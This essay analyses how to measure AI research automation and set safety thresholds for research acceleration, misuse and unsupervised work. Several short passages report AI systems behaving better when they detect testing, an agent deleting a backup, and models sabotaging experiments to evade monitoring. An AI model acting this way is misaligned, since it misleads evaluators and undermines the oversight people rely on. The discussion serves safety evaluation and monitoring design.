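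A threshold for the speed of research, by contrast, doesn't require AI to have any judgement. If people choose the directions and agents do nearly everything else, research could go twice as fast while METR's staff still reject every evaluation the models design.

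## Which measure suits which safety threshold

Suppose 20,000 of America's roughly 160 million workers develop leading AI models. If AI took over all their work, the share of American work that AI can do would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a figure like Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 40.2%. Yet thresholds for AI research exist to detect when AI takes over this work.

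Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a reason to measure AI's share of work across the whole economy as well. Most of a researcher's tasks depend on skills besides reasoning, such as acting independently and keeping track of a long project, so an AI that could do the entire job could also do most other jobs. If that is right, a high economy-wide share would be a sign that AI can replace researchers completely. But AI can speed up research long before then, and misuse doesn't require AI to be good at most jobs.

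### Faster AI research

The worry behind these thresholds, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes it, is that many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months. If AI affects a share $f$ of researchers' working time and makes that part $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If tasks that take 80% of a job's time become ten times as fast, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Removing those tasks entirely makes it five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, and Blekhman uses it to argue for low expectations in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens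 the project by less than 5%.

The last few percent of the work affect the speed-up most. Removing 80% of the time gives a speed-up of 5, removing 90% gives 10, and removing 95% gives 20. If a researcher estimates $f$ at 90% but could be wrong by five points either way, the speed-up could be from about 7 to 20.

The share $f$ must also be a share of the work people did before they had AI, excluding any work agents have added since. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be worth far less than people working ten times as fast. The speed-up $s$ must include the time spent checking the AI's work. If a ten-hour task takes one hour with AI and another hour to review, $s$ is 5, and the 3.6 in the example drops to 2.8.

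#### Bottlenecks and reorganised work

The formula assumes that research always needs the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of the work that has become faster. The Cobb-Douglas function, a common economic model, lets one kind of work partly substitute for another and gives a speed-up of $s^f$. With the same 80% and tenfold figures, the speed-up is 6.3, more than the formula gives even if the 80% takes no time.

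Kwa uses Anthropic's code output to test the assumption that the mix of work is fixed. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the mix couldn't change, they could use at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much. The assumption could still be right if at least three quarters of that code adds nothing, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* does call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive. That estimate would be close to two if AI used 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same function. The 1.83 is a rough figure based on ten of the developers in an early-2025 trial.

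Redwood Research assumes that the pace of algorithmic research scales with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, because experiments also need computing power. If researchers work four times as fast, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Algorithms account for perhaps two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress is only about 1.75 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives computing power and labour equal weight. She also argues that the speed-up has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed. Its staff survey had put the uplift at four, so Redwood Research takes the required uplift to be about 40, though it doubts the survey measured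 anything so definite.

The last column below applies the speed-up formula to these estimates.

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Share of researchers' time AI would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa (research only, without larger training runs) | 3.5 | 71% |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | 81% |
| Cotra, when the acceleration begins | 4 to 9 | 75% to 89% |
| Cotra, after several months of it | About 10 | 90% |
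| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | About 40 | 97.5% |

Even a perfect measurement of how much research work AI can do wouldn't show whether progress had doubled. A threshold for acceleration needs a measure of the pace of progress itself, from research ideas to better models. The baseline should be the company's own pace before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses the fastest rate the company sustained in that period. Average success rates are good enough for an acceleration threshold, since a failed experiment wastes time and computing power but rarely does other harm.

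Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling METR observed at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, which is a reason not to extrapolate the current pace very far.

For full automation thresholds, the lowest success rate on any essential task is more informative than the average. A reply in the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that an AI that outperforms all human researchers must, by definition, do so at whatever task would otherwise hold it back.

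### Misuse

Someone who wants to do damage can keep trying. If an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

An employer would have little use for a tool that fails at a task 19 times out of 20, and an estimate that requires a 50% success rate would not count that task as work AI can do.

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can recognise a success and keep trying after failures. People who break into a computer network usually know when they have succeeded. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may not be able to tell whether the result works, and each attempt could take weeks. At two weeks each, 50 attempts would take almost two years. A failure can also end the attempts. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each failed break-in and locking the attacker out for good, the chance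 of getting in falls from 92% to about 34%.

The attempts also have to be independent. If "5%" means the AI can always break into one network in 20 and never the others, attacking the same network 50 times is no better than attacking it once. But an attacker who doesn't care which network they get into can try 50 different ones.

A model passes a misuse test if the attack works, however clumsy it is. The task should be either the whole project or the step where people usually fail, because a model that helps with all the easy steps may get a high average score but add little danger.

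For many of these thresholds, the relevant baseline is what a novice could do without the model. Suppose novices succeed in 1% of attempts using a search engine and in 5% using the model. Over 50 independent attempts, their chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 92%. If they also succeeded in 5% of attempts with the search engine alone, the model would have added nothing, however high its benchmark scores. Experts are the better baseline if the concern is that a model could find software flaws no specialist has found.

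### Work without supervision

When an AI runs a company's systems overnight, a single mistake can be enough to cause harm. If a job has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them go right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

For a job of about 100 steps to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time. An AI that gets 99% of steps right on the first try would reach that rate if it noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes. Testing each step separately doesn't measure how often the AI fixes its own mistakes, so the test should cover everything the AI does between one human check and the next.

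Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends METR's 80% time horizon over the 50% one for deciding how much work to hand over without review. That is sensible, but 80% is still low for this purpose. If its failures are independent, an AI that succeeds at 80% of tasks gets five in a row right only about a third of the time.

The pass mark should also cover what the AI does along the way, so an agent that finishes its task but deletes a backup hasn't passed. Serious incidents like this are rare, so testing for them takes many runs. To be 95% confident that they happen in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them, and that they behave better then. Records from real use are therefore an important check on the tests.

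*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that suit this threshold. A company could instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of its systems and count how often its monitoring catches the attempt. It could also track how many faults turn up in AI-written work at different levels of human review, and keep a list of the actions AI may take without approval. For ordinary mistakes, the natural baseline is the staff who do the job now, working under their existing checks.

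Deliberate sabotage is more like misuse in that even a low success rate would matter, because a model could make many attempts to get around its monitoring.

### How strong the test conditions should be

To show that a model is too weak to cause harm, a tester has to find out the most it can do. Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $20 and has a 5% chance of success. A tester who makes one attempt per task will report a 5% success rate, but an attacker with $1,000 can make 50 attempts and has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The test should therefore include good software, repeated attempts and a budget like that of a determined attacker. A test of research acceleration should include the tools the company's own researchers use, since they have a strong incentive to get the most out of a model.

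Strong test conditions suit a misuse threshold because it concerns the minority of users who would try to do harm, though they can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in most users' hands. Tools also improve after a release, and a company can't take back a stolen model. But results from different set-ups are hard to compare, which Chan and colleagues list among the weaknesses of capability tests. Reporting results for both a standard set-up and the strongest one allows comparison without hiding the danger.

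If an AI will work without supervision, testing it with better tools than it will have in practice can hide failures. The company should test it with the same software, budget and messy files it will have in real use, then add difficulties such as misleading instructions.

| | Research acceleration | Misuse | Work without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to detect | AI progress speeding up | A person gaining the ability to do serious harm | Failures that nobody catches in time |
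| Unit of work | The whole research process | The whole harmful project, or its hardest step | Everything between two human checks |
| Pass mark | Better models result | The attack works | The result is right and nothing harmful happened on the way |
| Success rate that matters | The average | Even a few percent, if retries are cheap | Often 99.9% or more per step |
| Baseline | The company's pace before AI contributed much | Usually a novice without the model | Current staff and their checks |
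| Test conditions | The company's best models and tools, on real work | Strong tools, many attempts, large budget | As in real use, plus added difficulties |
| Early indicator | Success on long research tasks | Success on the hardest step | Faults and sabotage that monitoring misses |

### One number or several

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain level. Such a limit is easy to state, and developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be before they finish training it.

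Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve and arguing that loss isn't enough. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the reasons: loss doesn't capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training; developers can shift it by changing how they train or evaluate a model; and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

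The published scores support the first of these points. The ability scores in the table are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 are more capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast loss falls, which removes much of the appeal of using it as a common measure.

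Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, because no single measure tracks them perfectly. Some of the measures are more informative together. For example, if AI is making more of the important decisions and the number of faults in its work is also rising, that is more concerning than either trend alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers only three public measurements: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

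Using many indicators makes false alarms more likely. If each of 14 independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is a 51% chance that at least one will occur. Requiring two alarms before anyone acts lowers the chance of a mistaken response to 15%, but may delay the response to a real danger. A company could also point to whichever indicator looks best. It can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which measure triggers the response to each threshold, and using the others to check whether that measure still works. The public then gets one number for each danger, which is nearly as simple as a single overall number and much harder to misread.

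### Capability tests or effects inside companies

Capability tests can give a warning before a model has affected anything, and outsiders can repeat them on released models. Their main weakness is that good results may not carry over to real work. Naam makes this objection most strongly, citing figures from OpenAI and Google that are far below what benchmark trends imply. Chan and colleagues add that the tests mostly cover software engineering and give little evidence of how well models choose research ideas.

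Observing effects inside companies avoids the question of whether test results carry over, but those effects are hard to measure. According to METR's progress report, its trials comparing developers with and without AI are no longer reliable, partly because some developers refuse to work without AI and partly because many run several agents at once, so the time they take for a single task means little. Survey results depend on how people understand the question. In April 2026, when Anthropic's survey gave a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research guessed that AI was worth as much as having everyone work about 1.55 times as fast. Redwood still thinks careful surveys of well-informed staff are among the best methods available. METR found a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, to be weak evidence and recommended both better surveys and more leading indicators.

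Effects also take time to become visible. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on about a year of faster progress, during which a company moving at twice its old pace makes two years' worth of progress. It therefore makes sense to prepare safeguards for acceleration when capability tests reach a set level, and to adjust that level if the observed pace shows that the tests were misleading. Safeguards against misuse shouldn't wait for observed effects either, because that would mean waiting for an attack.

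### Early warnings and false alarms

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of automated AI research. Some observers expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second group will regard many early warnings as false alarms.

A dispute of this kind has already arisen over cyberattacks. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair argument against treating benchmark scores alone as a warning of danger, but it is weaker evidence that the danger wasn't real. A release with a 10% chance of causing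 a catastrophe would cause none nine times out of ten.

False alarms do matter, since a company that has delayed a model for nothing will be less willing to do it again. The more a response costs, the surer the company should be before acting. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and either of two responses would prevent it. Extra monitoring for $10 million is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, while a $2 billion delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. A company can therefore start monitoring on the basis of an early, unreliable indicator and require stronger evidence before delaying a model. METR's finding that Anthropic's models posed a low risk in July, but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, fits this approach. The warning would have been early, as intended, and the right response was to prepare safeguards.
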